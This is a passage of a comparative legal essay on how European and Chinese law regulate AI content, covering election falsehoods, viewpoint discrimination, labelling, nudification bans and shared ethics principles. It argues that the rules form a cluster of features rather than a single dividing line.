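The text of the rule on lawful election falsehoods, by contrast, looks acceptable on nearly every feature, but it is vague, and courts rarely examine most of the pressure it creates. Whether suppression protects voters depends partly on the falsehood. A wrong polling date can make a voter miss the election, whatever her politics. A false claim that immigrants cast thousands of illegal votes may mislead people too, but it is also an accusation against the authorities who ran the election. Officials who suppress such a claim may be protecting voters, themselves, or both, and may learn only later whether it was false.

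Here, rules written by the EU itself, rather than by its member states, come closest to viewpoint rules. Officials have taken an interest in "anti-EU" and "populist" content, and a company can meet their expectations by quietly training a model to avoid one side's claims. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama see a similar danger in duties to reduce "hateful" and "radicalizing" content. They cite regulators who criticised chatbots for "biased" voting advice and for output "offensive" to government officials.

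A complaint that a chatbot gives voters bad advice should be treated differently from a complaint that it has offended a minister. In October 2025 the Dutch data protection authority warned that chatbots steered voters towards the same two parties, one on the far right and one on the left, whatever the voters had asked for. Its complaint was about bad advice to people of many opinions. A regulator who acted on the second kind of complaint would be protecting the minister, and would be much closer to Article 4 of the Interim Measures.

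China's duty to uphold socialist values is hard to classify for another reason. Several of the values, such as honesty and friendship, would offend almost nobody, and the official tests check mainly for banned content. If regulators enforced only the parts on discrimination and terrorism, the duty would be fairly similar to European rules. But regulators also enforce the parts that protect the Party, so the duty belongs with the ban on inciting subversion.

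### Where the two laws overlap

Much of Chinese AI law, including its bans on promoting terrorism and discrimination, would be unremarkable in Europe. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that China has required visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated text, images, audio and video since September 2025. Europe's labelling rules closely resemble these.

Even so, European and Chinese rules can require the same refusal for different reasons. Image generators in both places may refuse to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude. If an adult asks for a nude picture of herself and gives explicit consent, the EU's ban no longer applies, but China's ban on obscene content still does. The European rule protects her control over her own image, while the Chinese rules also protect public morals.

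Fung and Etienne emphasize the overlap more. They conclude that the Chinese and European ethics guidelines complement each other, should be adopted together, and reflect values that are "universal in their core". Both sets include fairness, privacy, safety and transparency. They also argue that engineers everywhere learn the same scientific method, publish at the same conferences and work on the same international standards, so they could put shared principles into practice together.

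The best evidence against this conclusion comes from their own paper, which warns that people can agree on a word and mean different things by it:

| Principle | In the European guidelines | In the Chinese guidelines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fairness | Protecting people from groups defined by, for example, gender, ethnicity or disability | Improving all industries, reducing regional inequality and preventing data monopolies |
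| Privacy | Protection from companies and from the state | Protection from companies and criminals, while the state keeps full access |
| Transparency | A requirement | Something to improve continuously |

Under the European guidelines, people should also be able to contest an AI system's decisions and get redress. Fung and Etienne say that the Chinese guidelines are based on the assumption that citizens trust the state to protect them, and cite surveys in which Chinese people report high trust in their government. Such surveys are hard to interpret in a country that punishes people for criticising the government, though much of the trust may be sincere after decades of economic growth.

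The paper compares voluntary principles from 2019 and describes China's approach to AI ethics as not ideological. Two years after the paper, the Interim Measures made socialist values a legal duty. According to the paper, China outlaws disinformation because it promotes discord, so the main concern is a falsehood's effect on social harmony.

A narrower version of the universal-core claim is more convincing. Chinese and European lawmakers largely agree that AI should not help people make weapons of mass destruction, steal identities, or discriminate against job applicants. Engineers could build common safety tests on that agreement. But it doesn't extend to whether a chatbot may argue for a change of government, and a shared list of principles can hide the disagreement because neither side includes the question.

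### A line, a scale or a cluster?

No single feature cleanly separates the European rules from the Chinese ones among the seven compared. Europe's Holocaust denial laws restrict a viewpoint, China's ban on inciting subversion does not require anyone to affirm a view, and Cyprus's law on false news protects the state.

A scale from "protects people" to "imposes a doctrine" would allow for degrees, but it would need a way to combine the features into one score. Two people could, for example, rank a ban on Holocaust denial and pressure against election falsehoods differently without either being mistaken. Someone who cares most about equal treatment of opinions would consider the ban worse, because it openly excludes an opinion and the pressure names none. Someone who cares most about accountability would consider the pressure worse, because it is vague and hard to challenge, while the ban is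 narrow, public and easy to argue against.

The rules are better described by a cluster of features that tend to occur together, although a rule can have some without the others. A government that wants to protect its own standing has to restrict criticism of itself, so it needs viewpoint rules. Those rules would often fail if they were weighed against free expression, and people could freely contest them only if they were allowed to repeat the criticism. The two Chinese political rules have nearly all of these features, while the rules on weapons, nudification and hiring have almost none.

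The cluster also mixes two kinds of facts. Whom a rule protects, whether it singles out a viewpoint, and whether it requires affirmation depend mostly on the rule itself. How much weight free expression carries and whether people can bring a challenge depend on the surrounding legal system, so similarly worded rules can have different results in different countries.

A German law against disparaging the state or its symbols shows the difference. It protects the state's standing and disfavours an opinion. German courts convicted a man under it for distributing a book whose cover showed someone urinating on the German flag during a military ceremony. In 1990 the Constitutional Court overturned the conviction because the picture was satire and the lower courts had given too little weight to artistic freedom. Insulting the national flag is also a crime in China, but no court there can set aside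 a conviction on constitutional grounds.

A rule can therefore move within the cluster without any change to its text. The Commission's guidelines would move closer to the Chinese rules if it began to single out one side's election falsehoods and companies kept complying before it issued a decision that anyone could challenge. China's ban on inciting subversion would move in the other direction if a Chinese court ruled that a chatbot's peaceful argument for a second party did not violate it, and regulators accepted the ruling.
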